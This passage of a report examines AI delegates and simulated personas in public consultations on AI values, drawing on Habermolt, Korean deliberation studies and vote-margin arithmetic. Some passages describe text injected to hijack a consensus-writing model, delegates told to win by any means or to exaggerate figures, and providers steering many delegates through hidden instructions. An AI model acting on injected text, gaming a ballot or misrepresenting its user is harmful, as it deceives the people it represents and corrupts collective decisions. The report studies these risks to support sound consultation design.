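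The researchers trained six models on half the participants and had them predict the other half's choices from details such as age, education and political leaning. The best model was right 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models generally did better than assuming that everyone backs their own side's candidate on every policy. They predicted liberals more accurately than conservatives, and graduates more accurately than non-graduates. In some cases, a model gave the same answer less than 70% of the time when the researchers swapped the order of the two proposals.

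The group results looked better. The choices of a random 5% of participants, about 13 people, were a poor guide to which proposals were popular overall (an R² of about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match). Adding predicted choices for more people raised this to about 0.75. But a method can estimate a population well while misrepresenting many of its members, if the errors cancel out. Gudiño and colleagues concluded that the models of the time were not ready to be used in full augmented democracy systems.

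Later work found that how well models match people's votes depends heavily on the type of ballot. In *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) simulated real voters from their known backgrounds and attitudes. Their models matched individual choices 84.5% of the time in two-way US elections. In the Swiss city of Aarau, where residents chose among many local projects, the match was about 28% for a survey and 6% for the actual vote. *LLM Voting* (2024) found that models' votes on local projects lacked diversity. Giving the models personas made some of their preferences more human but also made the models more self-interested than people.

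Most of these models are now obsolete, and newer ones may well do better. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, has since extended the approach to whole political parties, using agents built from the records of Swiss members of parliament. The statements these agents negotiated often covered more of a party's internal views than its official communications did, mainly for left and centre-leaning parties.

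### Habermolt

The best evidence from actual use comes from Habermolt, a public website where AI agents deliberate for their users. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, describe the platform when it had 159 agents, 140 deliberations and 2,404 opinions. It works like this:

1. The agent interviews its user in a chat and saves notes on their values.
2. On a schedule that the user sets, it looks through the open deliberations and joins those for which its notes seem sufficient. The user can also send it to a particular deliberation, which starts an interview on that topic.
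3. It writes an opinion of two to four sentences on the user's behalf.
4. It reads everyone's opinions and can propose a statement for the whole group.
5. It ranks all the proposed statements, and the Schulze method picks a winner. When somebody adds a statement, the platform puts it in the middle of each existing ranking until the agents update them.

Users can edit the notes, opinions, statements and rankings at any time, and the platform then recalculates the result.

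The average agent wrote about 15 opinions. The UK discussions took people about 20 minutes per question, so a person would have needed around five hours to discuss 15 questions. Habermolt saves time, but Low and colleagues found signs that the opinions were losing some of their users' individuality. They measured how similar the opinions within each deliberation were, on a scale where 1 means the most similar.

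| How the agent wrote the opinion | Average similarity | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| From saved notes, without the user | 0.745 | 766 |
| Through an agent that the user ran elsewhere | 0.747 | 107 |
| After an interview on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions that agents had written without their users began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Nearly all of those agents had substantial notes, but agents with longer notes did not write more distinctive opinions. The agents that users ran elsewhere probably used a wider range of models, yet their opinions were just as similar.

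None of this directly measures fidelity. People who join a website about AI deliberation may agree with each other, and an opinion can be distinctive and still misrepresent the user. The measure picks up shared wording as well as shared views. Only 33 opinions followed a topic interview, and the users who completed one may differ from those who didn't. Habermolt could test fidelity by asking users to write an opinion and rank the statements before they see what their agents submitted.

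The figures on corrections are just as hard to interpret. Only 8 of the 91 users whose agents had submitted opinions through the platform ever revised one. The other 83 may have been happy with the opinions, or may never have looked at them.

The few users who objected often said that the agent had overstated their view. One changed a description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. The platform instructs agents to open with a clear claim and avoid hedging, which may partly explain the overstatement. Others wanted the agent to mention a second consideration, and one couldn't understand the opinion.

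Low and colleagues also compared Habermolt's winning statements with those from nine other methods. Two language models judged Habermolt's the most representative, though usually too vague to act on. The models relied on the agents' notes and opinions without asking the users, so any mistake in the notes carried over into the models' judgments.

### How delegates change the threat model

Reversing a majority takes only half as many changed ballots as fake ones, because each change removes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. If N people answer a yes-or-no question and a share p is on the more popular side, the result reverses when

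changed ballots > N × (2p − 1) / 2

If 1,000 people split 55–45, reversing the result takes 51 changed ballots or 101 fake ones. If all 1,000 used AI delegates, a model that got 51 of the 550 majority ballots wrong and made no errors on the minority ballots would reverse the result without anyone intending it. Every ballot would still belong to a real person who had passed an identity check and agreed to be represented.

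#### One model behind many delegates

Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, describe a delegate's average answer with a simple formula:

delegate's answer = w × user's view + (1 − w) × model's default view

The weight w runs from 0 to 1 and rises as the user reveals more. Suppose the five people who rated how freely a chatbot should offer political opinions now use delegates, the model's default is 8, and each user reveals enough to make w one half.

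| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Person 5 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real rating | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Delegate's rating | 5 | 6 | 6.5 | 7 | 8 | 6.5 |

The median moves from 5 to 6.5 although nobody lied. The person at 8 doesn't need to tell the delegate anything, while the person at 2 has to explain the most to be represented fairly.

The tilt also undermines the median's protection against misreports. If the person at 5 claims to be at 2, the delegate submits 5 and the median falls to 6, closer to what that person wants. The median rule is still strategyproof for whoever submits the ballot, but the tilt gives users a reason to mislead their delegates.

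It is not known how strongly real delegates share such a tilt. The nearest evidence comes from questions with right answers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that errors in rough numerical estimates correlated at about 0.9 between two answers from the same model and 0.6 between answers from different models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three leading companies' models correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. At a correlation of 0.6, the typical error in an average of 1,000 answers would be 77% as large as in a single answer, compared with about 3% if the errors were independent.

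Delegates may do better than this because each has notes about a different person, but Habermolt's repeated opening phrase suggests that the notes don't always have much effect.

#### Who can steer the delegates

A provider can change thousands of delegates at once by updating a model or its hidden instructions. It might do so by accident, but it also has a conflict of interest when the consultation is about AI. The options in Anthis and colleagues' experiment included higher taxes on AI companies and making developers responsible when people use their AI to create bioweapons. Gudiño and colleagues point out that users can limit this power by switching providers, but users first have to notice that something is wrong.

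An outsider could also interfere through the text that delegates read. Gudiño-Rosero tested models that wrote a consensus statement from several people's opinions, and replaced one opinion with text meant to hijack the model. This often changed the statement's position, especially where the original consensus was ambiguous. The experiment did not involve delegates, but Habermolt's agents read each other's opinions, so a hostile entry could reach many of them.

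#### Delegates that play to win

A user can also tell a delegate to get the best result by any means, which makes it a strategic adviser that also submits the ballot. Habermolt would help such a delegate because it displays how agents have ranked the statements and never closes a deliberation automatically, so the delegate could keep testing new rankings against the current ones. Low and colleagues don't report that anyone did this.

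A delegate can gain influence in discussions without misreporting anything. Anthis and colleagues ran thousands of budget discussions among delegates for simulated people, and randomly varied the delegates' instructions. In the runs that used only Google's Gemini models, the final budget had 75.0% in common with the budget a represented person wanted, compared with 68.8% when groups discussed the same topic without a delegate for that person. Having a delegate therefore increased the overlap by about 6 percentage points.

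The instructions a delegate receives could matter as much as having one. Asking for messages of 100 words instead of 5 added about 3.4 points. The least cooperative setting added about 3.1 compared with the most cooperative, and stating exact figures added 2.5. If these effects add up, a user who used all three would gain about 9 points over one who did the opposite. Exaggerated figures worked no better than accurate ones. This is mildly reassuring, but the delegates followed a general instruction to exaggerate and didn't calculate the best false figure. Delegates that spoke last also had more influence than those that spoke first.

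### Consent, inspection and correction

A person who agrees to have a delegate may be approving one answer or handing over every future decision. The Habermolt figures support narrow consent, with an interview on each topic, though 33 opinions are weak evidence. The user should know which company's model will represent them, whether it can vote or only join the discussion, and when the permission ends. Delegates should also be able to abstain. Habermolt's instructions let an agent say it has no clear position when its notes give no clear signal.

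Organisers may be tempted to enrol everyone automatically when few people opt in. If only 2% opt in, an agent that votes in the names of the other 98% is using their identities without their consent.

It is hard for users to check whether a delegate represented them well. Fulay and colleagues recommend notifying people of each vote and the reasons for it, but a well-written explanation can persuade the user that the delegate was right. In Anthis and colleagues' experiment, people's own budgets shifted by an average of 13.9 percentage points between the start and end of the delegate process. If the organiser only asks afterwards whether the delegate represented them well, some will compare it with a view they have just acquired. Confidential discussions, one of the promised benefits of delegates, make checking harder because the user can't read what the delegate said.

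A better check is to ask 200 randomly chosen users to fill in the ballot before they see the delegate's version. Suppose 20 delegates answer a yes-or-no question differently from their users. If ten errors go each way, they cancel out in the total. If 18 delegates changed "yes" to "no" and two did the reverse, the net shift is 16 in 200. Among 1,000 delegates that would be 80 ballots, enough to turn a real 55–45 majority into a 47–53 defeat. People also change their minds, so the organiser should have another group answer twice without delegates, to see how many answers change anyway.

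Correction can't be much of a safeguard if fewer than one user in ten ever uses it. Habermolt emails each user weekly about the agent action that seems most likely to misrepresent them. A language model chooses the action by comparing what the agent did with the saved notes, so it will probably miss errors in the notes. Correcting the notes changes only future opinions. The user has to find and fix old ones individually, and there are more of these if the agent has been active.

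An organiser could instead set a deadline for users to confirm their delegates' ballots and publish the result with and without the unconfirmed ballots. If the two results differ, the delegates may have decided the outcome, or the people who confirmed may hold different views from those who didn't.

### Limits on delegation

Organisers can limit how many delegates run on the same model, but this helps less than it might seem, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. A limit would still stop one provider from steering every delegate.

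The discussion is easier to standardise. An organiser can give every delegate the same message length and basic instructions, and randomise the speaking order. Anthis and colleagues suggest speaking budgets, such as ten turns that a delegate can use at any point, but nobody has tested them. The organiser should also hide the rankings until the end, as with any running total.

The counting method can also reduce the effect of some errors. In Aarau, Majumdar and colleagues found that the results from AI ballots matched the human results about 70% of the time under proportional methods, which give groups of voters a share of the budget in line with their size. The match was much poorer under a method that funds the most popular projects. However, a proportional method can't remove an error that most delegates share.

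The strongest limit on delegates is to let them discuss and draft while people cast the final vote themselves. Most participants in Anthis and colleagues' study preferred to take part directly, and one complained of having "no agency" after the short interview. A final vote would use some of the time delegates save, and many people wouldn't bother. But reading two short statements and choosing one takes a few minutes, and the organiser would then have a ballot that the person had seen.

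## Using simulated participants with no person behind them

A simulated participant, such as a language model told to answer as a 45-year-old nurse from Busan, has nobody behind it who could cast that final vote. Researchers already use such personas to study AI policy. For example, *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) simulates how adults with different skills would judge Canada's national AI strategy.

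An organiser might use personas to raise arguments nobody in the room has made, to rehearse a consultation, or to provide evidence of what the public thinks. Each use depends on different assumptions.

| Use | What has to be true | What doesn't matter |
|---|---|---|
| Raising missing arguments | The arguments are relevant and new, and real people decide what they are worth | Whether the personas' opinions match anyone's |
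| Rehearsing a process | The personas react as people would in the respect being tested, such as misreading a question | Whether they match the public in other respects |
| Counting simulated views as public opinion | The answers match the public's on this question, overall and by group, and change as people's would if the process includes discussion | Whether the answers sound like a real person |

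### Personas against Korean surveys

Counting simulated views is the most demanding use of simulated participants. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), a team mainly from the South Korean university KAIST, tested it in detail in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*. They took 640 ready-made Korean profiles, balanced by sex, age, education and region, and had a language model answer eight policy questions as each of them. The questions came from two national surveys of about 3,000 people each, one on the environment and one on the low birth rate. Each question offered two positions, such as putting environmental protection first or putting economic growth first. The team repeated the exercise with six models, all with their reasoning modes off.

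The personas missed the survey results by 23 to 31 percentage points on average, depending on the model. On one question about housing support, 98% of the main model's personas chose looser income limits for home loans, compared with 53% of real people. Real opinion was fairly evenly divided on most of the eight questions, so an organiser who assumed a 50–50 split on every question would have missed by only 9 points.

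The simulated differences between groups were no more accurate. The surveys allowed 110 comparisons, such as whether older people favoured a position more than younger people. The main model, GPT-6-sol, got the direction right in 49, reversed it in 51 and showed no difference in 10. When the real gap was more than 5 points, the model reversed the direction more often than it got it right.

With no persona, the model's answers were 41 points from the surveys. Adding sex, age, education and region cut that to 30 points, but adding a full life story didn't help further, leaving the gap at 31. The personas were also too alike. When the team used the original environmental questionnaire, which let people choose their top two from eight or nine options, two personas of the same sex, age, education and region picked the same pair almost half the time. Two real people did so 4% to 8% of the time.

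A bigger simulation wouldn't fix these errors. A random sample of 640 real people has a margin of error of about 4 points, and a sample of 640,000 would reduce it to about 0.1. Simulating 640,000 personas would make the result just as stable, but it would still be about 31 points from the truth.

### Debates without listeners

Jang and colleagues then put the personas into groups of six, three on each side, for three rounds of debate. They asked each persona privately for its position before the debate and after every round. Depending on the model, 41% to 50% of them had switched sides by the end, which looks like successful deliberation.

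In another version, each agent saw only its own earlier statements. Between 39% and 44% still changed sides, and in five of the six models the groups ended with nearly the same split as in the real debates. Hearing the others made some difference, mostly on the one question that had divided the main model's personas from the start, but most of the movement would have happened without it.

This would have been hard to notice from the transcripts. Two other models scored the debates for reasoning, respect and attention to other speakers. Groups in which no agent changed its mind scored at least as well on almost every measure as groups in which many did.

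One extra line in the prompt affected how often agents changed sides far more than the discussion did. When the line reminded each agent of its starting position before it first spoke, the rate of side changes fell from about half to 1% or less with GPT-6-sol, and to between 1% and 27% with the other models. An organiser could therefore make the simulated public look stubborn or open-minded by adding or deleting that line.

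### The Shin-Kori nuclear poll

Simulating a real deliberation is a harder test. In 2017, a South Korean panel considered whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, in a deliberative poll, which surveys people before and after they receive balanced information and discuss it. Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from records of the first survey, giving each agent one respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents read short summaries of both sides, then debated in groups of six.

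The table shows the share that wanted to resume construction, leaving out the undecided.

| | At the start | After information | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0% | 41.0% | 44.2% |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2% | 38.6% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7% | 34.0% | 30.6% |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4% | 34.7% | 36.9% |
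| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% |

All six simulations ended with a majority for halting construction, while the real panel recommended resuming it. The panel's views hardly changed during its discussions, but the simulated groups' views shifted by up to 18 points. All six models could state the panel's recommendation when the researchers asked directly, so the agents failed to reproduce an outcome that was already in the models' training data.

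The comparison is somewhat unfair to the simulations, because the panel had a three-day session with experts and moderators, while the agents had only two summaries of about 340 Korean characters each. The agents did much better on group differences than in the first experiment. When two groups in the real survey differed by more than 5 points, the models put them in the right order in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons. Having each respondent's party may have helped, since the personas in the first experiment had none. Even so, the average error for a group was 10 to 32 points.

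*Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) found similar problems with changes of opinion, using data from America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll of 526 American voters. After the real event, participants' hostility towards the other party fell by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 10. After the same briefing, hostility among GPT-5.1's personas rose by 0.50. It fell by between 1.04 and 1.42 with three other models, five to seven times the human change, and barely moved with a fifth. These models are no longer current, but the control result is still useful. When Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefing with articles on pasta, gardening and chess, hostility fell by 0.75 in both models they tried. A persona that answers differently after a briefing may therefore not be responding to its content.

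### Simulations built from real people's accounts

Simulations do better when they start from what a particular person has said. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. The participants also took surveys twice, two weeks apart. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 predicts each person's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, without seeing the answers it has to predict.

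| Method | Answers correct |
|---|---|
| Always guess the sample's commonest answer | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographic details alone predicted people's answers barely better than always guessing the most common answer, which fits the Korean results. Using the interview and survey answers together closed about two thirds of the gap between the accuracy of that guess and the consistency with which people repeated their own answers.

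*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) explains that an earlier figure of 85% from this research is the simulation's accuracy divided by people's consistency with themselves. On the current numbers, always guessing the most common answer would score 75% by that measure. The paper also reports its own large test, in which simulated individuals were only modestly more accurate than the same model without personal information. Their answers correlated with real people's at just 0.20 on average, where 1 is a perfect match.

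Simulating individuals accurately doesn't guarantee an accurate picture of the public. Park and colleagues found that their best prompted simulations varied less than real people, and that their opinions followed ideology too closely. Several of the researchers have since founded, or hold shares in, companies that sell simulations, although they collected the data before those companies existed.

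Specialised training may help a system predict how groups differ. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that its system got the direction of group differences right 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics. On new questions, about 4.5% of the system's answers would have had to move to another option to match the real distribution, compared with 5.6% for the national figure. The gain over an ordinary national poll was therefore about one percentage point. These questions came from surveys of a kind the system had trained on, so an organiser asking about something no survey has covered shouldn't expect the same accuracy.

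There is a sound way to combine such predictions with real answers. Suppose an organiser has interviewed a panel of 10,000 people, puts a new question to a random 1,000 of them, and simulates all 10,000. The estimate is then

real average for the 1,000 + b × (simulated average for all 10,000 − simulated average for the 1,000)

where b depends on how well the simulated answers track the real ones. If the simulation is biased, the same bias appears in both simulated averages and cancels out. If r is the correlation between people's real and simulated answers, the 1,000 real answers become worth up to 1,000 / (1 − r²). With a correlation of 0.2 that is about 1,040 people, and with 0.6 about 1,560. The method needs a real person to match with each simulated one, like the AI delegates discussed earlier. An invented persona has no real answer to compare.

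### An empty chair at a student assembly

Raising arguments is a much less demanding task for simulated participants, because people can ignore a bad argument. In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) tried this at a three-day student assembly on how their university could become more sustainable. All 19 participants were students who had volunteered and already cared about the subject, so the assembly lacked university staff, local businesses and people with little interest in sustainability.

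Four small groups of students spent half an hour drafting questions for a panel of experts while software transcribed their discussion. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, then used the transcript to invent three people whom the assembly's decisions might affect. The students picked one and read what that person might object to or find missing. In one case they picked Tony, a small-business owner, and a student remarked that he did care about climate change but couldn't afford to act on it. Two groups later asked the experts about costs for small businesses, in words close to GPT-4o's suggestions.

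The students gave the tool an average of 6.16, apparently out of 7, for sparking discussion of missing perspectives. They rated the AI-written questions lower, at 5.42. They left most of these questions out of their final lists because the questions were too general or repeated the students' own. One student warned that the tool could become "a poor substitute" for inviting a wider range of people.

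The study had no control group, so a facilitator who asked "Who isn't here, and what would they say?" might have done as well. Fulay and Roy also didn't ask any business owners or university staff whether the personas represented them fairly. That matters less for raising arguments than it would in a poll, because the students could judge whether the cost to small businesses was worth a question regardless of who raised it. But they couldn't tell how many business owners shared the worry, and a persona with a name and a life story may make one plausible objection seem like the view of a whole group. One student suggested listing the missing points without the characters, which would avoid that problem, but other students liked the biographies because they made the concerns feel real.

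*Too Open for Opinion?* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2025) argues that free text suits this purpose better than ticked boxes because it can bring up views the organiser didn't think to list. Jang and colleagues' agents were useful in this way despite their poor record as a sample. The number of different reasons they gave nearly doubled over three rounds, and most agents gave reasons for both sides. The study had no list of the public's real arguments for comparison, so it can't show which ones the agents missed.

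### Rehearsing a consultation

Personas can also help an organiser find faults before anyone takes part. Ma and colleagues suggest reading simulated free-text answers to see how a question might be misunderstood. If several personas take "political opinions" to include facts about election results, the organiser should probably reword the question. If none does, people may still misread it, since a language model can follow a badly written sentence that would confuse a tired participant. Finding a misreading is therefore more informative than finding none, and the organiser still needs to run a pilot with people.

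Rehearsals are useful for checking that the form accepts every kind of answer, that a moderator can cope with 500 comments, or that the software can handle a tie. Given what happened with Shin-Kori, they are a poor way to predict how far a briefing or discussion will move opinion.

Simulated participants are also bad for deciding how many people to recruit. In the five experiments that Park and colleagues repeated, the typical simulation based on interviews and surveys exaggerated the effect by a factor of 4.9, and simulations based on demographics exaggerated it by a factor of 8.2. The number of people needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of its size. An organiser who relied on the interview and survey simulations would therefore recruit about 1/24 of the people needed, and one who relied on the demographic simulations about 1/67.

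Nor should personas replace resampled real ballots in tests of an aggregation rule, because they tend to lose the real spread of opinion.

### Does simulated deliberation differ in kind?

Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, argues that a simulated deliberation is a different kind of thing from a real one, not just a less accurate copy. The evidence comes from 1,980 runs, each with five agents, covering 12 topics that real citizens' assemblies had discussed and 11 combinations of models and settings. The agents answered a survey twice, and in two thirds of the runs they debated the topic in between. Flechtner judged the results in three ways.

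The quality of the discussion was about the same as in a human deliberative poll, 2.94 compared with 2.98 on a scale from 0 to 4. The agents did less well on the Deliberative Reason Index, which measures whether people who share reasons also share conclusions. For each pair of participants, it compares how closely their views on the relevant considerations correlate with how closely their policy rankings do:

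index = 1 − 2 × average difference between the two correlations

If two people's considerations correlate at 0.6 and their policy rankings at 0.2, the difference is 0.4 and their index is 0.2. Human assemblies raised the index by 0.099 on average. The agents raised it by 0.029 when they had detailed instructions on how to deliberate, but this gain tended to disappear on ethically contested topics.

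The biggest gap between the agents and people was in the diversity of their survey answers. The average distance between two agents' answers was 6.5 before the discussion, compared with 18.8 for people. Discussion brought people's answers slightly closer together and moved the agents' answers slightly further apart.

Flechtner's claim about a difference in kind rests mainly on this lack of diversity, but the agents in the main study had no personas. In a small follow-up, Flechtner gave agents value profiles based on real participants' answers, and the distance rose to 27.7, well above the human level. So an organiser can change how diverse the agents are, though the right level is hard to reach.

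The follow-up gives the claim some support, because the extra diversity didn't improve the index. The agents came to agree more about considerations but not about policies, whereas people moved further on policies. However, the follow-up covered only 60 debates on three topics with two models, and the change in the index wasn't clearly different from zero. The second survey also showed each agent its earlier answers, which may have discouraged change. Jang and colleagues found that a similar reminder almost stopped some agents from changing sides.

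The debates without listeners don't settle the question either, because Jang and colleagues had no matching group of people who thought about the questions alone, and people can change their minds that way too. The experiments show large differences between today's simulations and real assemblies, but better models or methods might reduce them.

A stronger argument that simulated participants differ in kind from real ones would apply even if the simulation were perfect. Members of a real assembly can reject a compromise, complain that the organiser has misrepresented them, and learn something they take home. A perfect simulation might predict all of this, but nobody would have agreed to anything. Pew Research Center (2026), a US polling organisation, says it doesn't use AI to create or model public opinion. It expects that AI may imitate people's answers more accurately in time, but considers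 asking real people a core point of polling.

That objection applies to presenting simulated views as the public's voice. It doesn't rule out using a simulation as a forecast, if the organiser calls it one and can show that it forecasts well.

### Preconditions for using simulations in policy

Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, propose three conditions:

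- **Don't treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical results.** Past discrimination has shaped the data on these groups, so matching the data isn't enough. Developers should also compare the simulation with what the communities themselves report, and the policy record should say prominently which groups it can't represent.
- **Don't simulate people without their participation.** They should help choose the scenarios and outcomes before anyone builds the simulation, and be able to dispute its interpretation before it informs a recommendation.
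- **Don't simulate without accountability.** The official record should name who commissioned the simulation, who made each important choice and who checked it. Whoever commissioned it shouldn't control the checking, and people it affects need a formal way to challenge it.

Luo and colleagues also worry about accurate simulations. A government that could predict how immigrants would respond to enforcement might use the predictions to improve services or to make deportations harsher. In a consultation on AI values, a company could use an accurate simulated public to find wording that makes an unpopular rule sound acceptable.

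Nobody has yet tested how well these proposals work. The second proposal would have ruled out the student assembly's personas, since nobody consulted the people they portrayed. That seems too strict for a list of suggestions that students were free to ignore. It makes more sense for a figure that enters a policy record, because Luo and colleagues warn that later officials may treat a provisional result as an established baseline.

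In a consultation on AI values, the participation condition would also require the organiser to involve a broad sample of the public, because the affected population is nearly everyone who uses a chatbot. The organiser could then ask those people the questions directly instead of simulating participants.

### When the organiser causes the distortion

An organiser that simulates the public can distort the result through its choice of model, personas and prompt, perhaps without meaning to. The attacks described so far, by contrast, need an outsider who lies, invents participants or influences delegates.

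In the Korean study, results varied widely with the model, the persona details and the prompt. Initial support for resuming reactor construction ranged from 29% to 89% across models given the same 498 records. On a question about which climate technology to prioritise, 12% of GPT-6-sol's personas preferred renewable energy when they had full life stories, 76% did when they had only four demographic details, and 100% did when the prompt just said "you are a Korean citizen". The real figure was 51%. Giving the reactors a fictional name and leaving out the date cut initial support for resuming construction among GPT-6-luna's personas from 69.5% to 43.2%.

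With personas, switching to a different model may be enough to reverse a majority. On three of the eight Korean survey questions, an organiser could have obtained a majority for either side by choosing among the six models. Averaging the models' results wouldn't always help, because on two other questions all six favoured the position that most people rejected.

A dishonest organiser might run six models with three kinds of persona and two wordings, then publish whichever of the 36 results it likes best. An honest organiser can also bias the result by adjusting the prompt until the answers look plausible, because the simulation then reproduces what the organiser already expected the public to think.

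An AI developer has a conflict of interest when it asks its own model to simulate members of the public and judge the company's rules. The company has already trained the model to follow those rules, so the personas' approval could simply reflect that training. Using another company's model avoids the most direct form of this problem, but that model's answers may also reflect its own developer's training.

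Mixing simulated and real answers can hide the distortion. Suppose 55% of 1,000 real people support a proposal, and the organiser adds answers from 9,000 personas, 30% of them in favour. The combined figure of 32.5% is much further from the public's view, but it looks more precise because the usual formula gives it a margin of error of 1 point instead of 3.

Identity checks and discounts for copies can't detect any of this. An organiser, or preferably somebody independent, should test the simulation on questions with recent survey results that the model is unlikely to have seen. If its answers are off by 25 points on average, a simulated 60–40 majority is almost no evidence of which side the public is on. Outsiders who have the model and the prompts can also rerun a simulation cheaply, unlike a survey of real people. They can't do this if a supplier keeps its personas secret or the developer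 retires the model.

### What the organiser should disclose

Luo and colleagues want the developers of simulations to publish a report that explains who built the simulation, whom they consulted, how they validated it, who should interpret the results and how others have used it. For a consultation on AI values, an organiser should add enough detail for a stranger to repeat the work:

- the number of real people and the number of personas, with separate results for each
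- the exact model version, its settings and the dates of the runs
- the source and full text of the personas, and any groups they leave out
- every prompt and briefing, including the order of the options
- every combination of model, persona and prompt that the organiser tried, with its result
- the average error on questions with known answers, next to the error from a simple guess such as an even split
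- who paid for the simulation, who checked it and which decisions it influenced.

The organiser should write down its choice of model, personas and prompts before seeing any results, because nobody can verify afterwards that it has reported every combination it tried.

If personas only suggested arguments, the organiser need only mark each suggestion as AI-generated and say that nobody from the group it describes has endorsed it. If the organiser reports simulated opinions, the notice belongs beside the headline figure. For the main model in the Korean study, it could read: "A language model answered these questions as 640 invented people. No member of the public answered them. The model's results differed from those of real surveys by an average of 31 percentage points."

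## Assessing one consultation from start to finish

The consultation in this section is invented. A developer is considering a rule that its assistant should warn users who seem to be making a bad decision, even if they haven't asked for advice. The developer asks 1,000 people, drawn at random from a survey company's panel, whether to adopt the rule, and will follow the majority. The result is 540 yes to 460 no.

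Most survey reports would add only a margin of error, here about 3 percentage points. The method note for Anthropic's Public Record, for instance, covers the panel, quotas, weights and margin of error, but doesn't mention screening for AI-written or duplicate answers. YouGov may well have screened for these, but readers can't tell.

### The yes-or-no vote

Misreports are no threat here, because a majority vote between two options is strategyproof.

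The yes side leads by 540 to 460, so 81 fake no votes would reverse the result. About 75 would be enough if each took a real person's place, and just 18 extra no votes would turn the result into a statistical tie. The developer also has to consider that the count may already include fake votes. If 81 of the yes votes are fake, the real participants voted no by 460 to 459.

Now suppose 300 of the 1,000 people send AI delegates, and these users split like everyone else, with 162 for yes and 138 for no. A share r of the delegates say no whatever their users think. More than 40 changed ballots are enough, so the result reverses when

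300 × 0.54 × r > 40

which means when r is more than about 25%. That is about 75 biased delegates, but some 34 of them would have users who wanted no anyway, so only 41 ballots would be wrong. The developer could truthfully report that 86% of delegates voted as their users wished, and still publish the wrong result.

If all 300 delegates voted at random instead, the expected lead would fall only from 80 to 56, so an accuracy figure is not much use unless you also know which way the errors lean.

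Finally, suppose the developer adds 200 simulated participants, of whom 20% say yes. Support falls to 580 out of 1,200, or 48%. The result would reverse if fewer than 30% of the simulated participants said yes. That threshold is 24 points below the share among real participants, and the personas in the Korean study differed from real survey results by 23 to 31 points on average.

This distortion is the easiest to remove, because the developer can leave the personas out. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (AAPOR, 2026) sets the standard for members of the main US association of pollsters. It doesn't count AI-generated cases as participants and requires researchers to report the number of human responses, so a member couldn't present this consultation as a survey of 1,200 people.

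### Small distortions add up

Checking each threat separately can make a result look safer than it is. Leaving simulations aside, the no side wins when

fake no votes + 2 × ballots wrongly changed to no > 80

Thirty fake votes and 26 changed ballots are enough together, although neither would be enough alone.

The same problem affects the developer's checks, which look for false yes votes because yes won. Suppose the developer contacts randomly chosen yes voters, and all 60 who reply confirm that they took part. If those 60 are typical of yes voters, the developer can be 95% confident that no more than about 27 of the 540 yes votes are fake. It also asks 100 randomly chosen delegate users to vote before they see their delegates' ballots. Six delegates turned a no into a yes, and two did the reverse. That is a net four extra yes votes per 100 delegates, or 12 among all 300, and perhaps as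 many as 29 after allowing for chance.

Neither check finds enough errors to reverse the result. But at their upper limits, 27 fake yes votes and 29 changed ballots would together take 85 votes off a lead of 80. They are unlikely to both be that high, and the developer can settle the matter with little extra work. Getting 100 confirmations instead of 60 lowers the limit on fake yes votes to 16 and the combined figure to 74, which is below the lead.

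Some ballots don't need checking because they couldn't have changed the outcome. *Computing the Margin of Victory in Preferential Parliamentary Elections* (2017) suggests comparing the number of votes that arrived through an insecure channel with the number needed to change the result. If 70 people had joined this consultation through an unprotected link, they couldn't have decided it, because even if all 70 were fake and voted yes, yes would still win by 470 to 460 without them.

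When an aggregation rule is too complicated for a simple formula, a computer can search for the ballots that matter most. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* for rankings of AI models based on people's choices between two answers. These rankings use the same kind of statistical model that developers use to train reward models. Their program estimates how much each choice affects the gap between two AI models, removes the most influential choices and recalculates the ranking.

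In data from Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing AI models, removing 2 of 57,477 choices changed which model came first. In both of those choices, a leading model had lost to one ranked below 40th. On MT-bench, which used carefully designed questions and expert judges, changing the top model required removing 92 of 3,355 choices. A large number of ballots therefore does not guarantee a secure result. Searching about 50,000 choices for a small set that would change the ranking takes under three minutes on a laptop, though the search can miss some fragile rankings. A developer that trains a reward model on public input could run this search before using the model.

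### Asking for a ranking

Suppose the developer decides that yes or no is too crude and offers four options:

- A: warn about any bad decision
- B: warn only about serious harm
- C: warn only when the user asks
- D: never warn.

It uses a Borda count. The 1,000 people honestly rank the options like this:

| People | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 300 | A B C D |
| 240 | B C A D |
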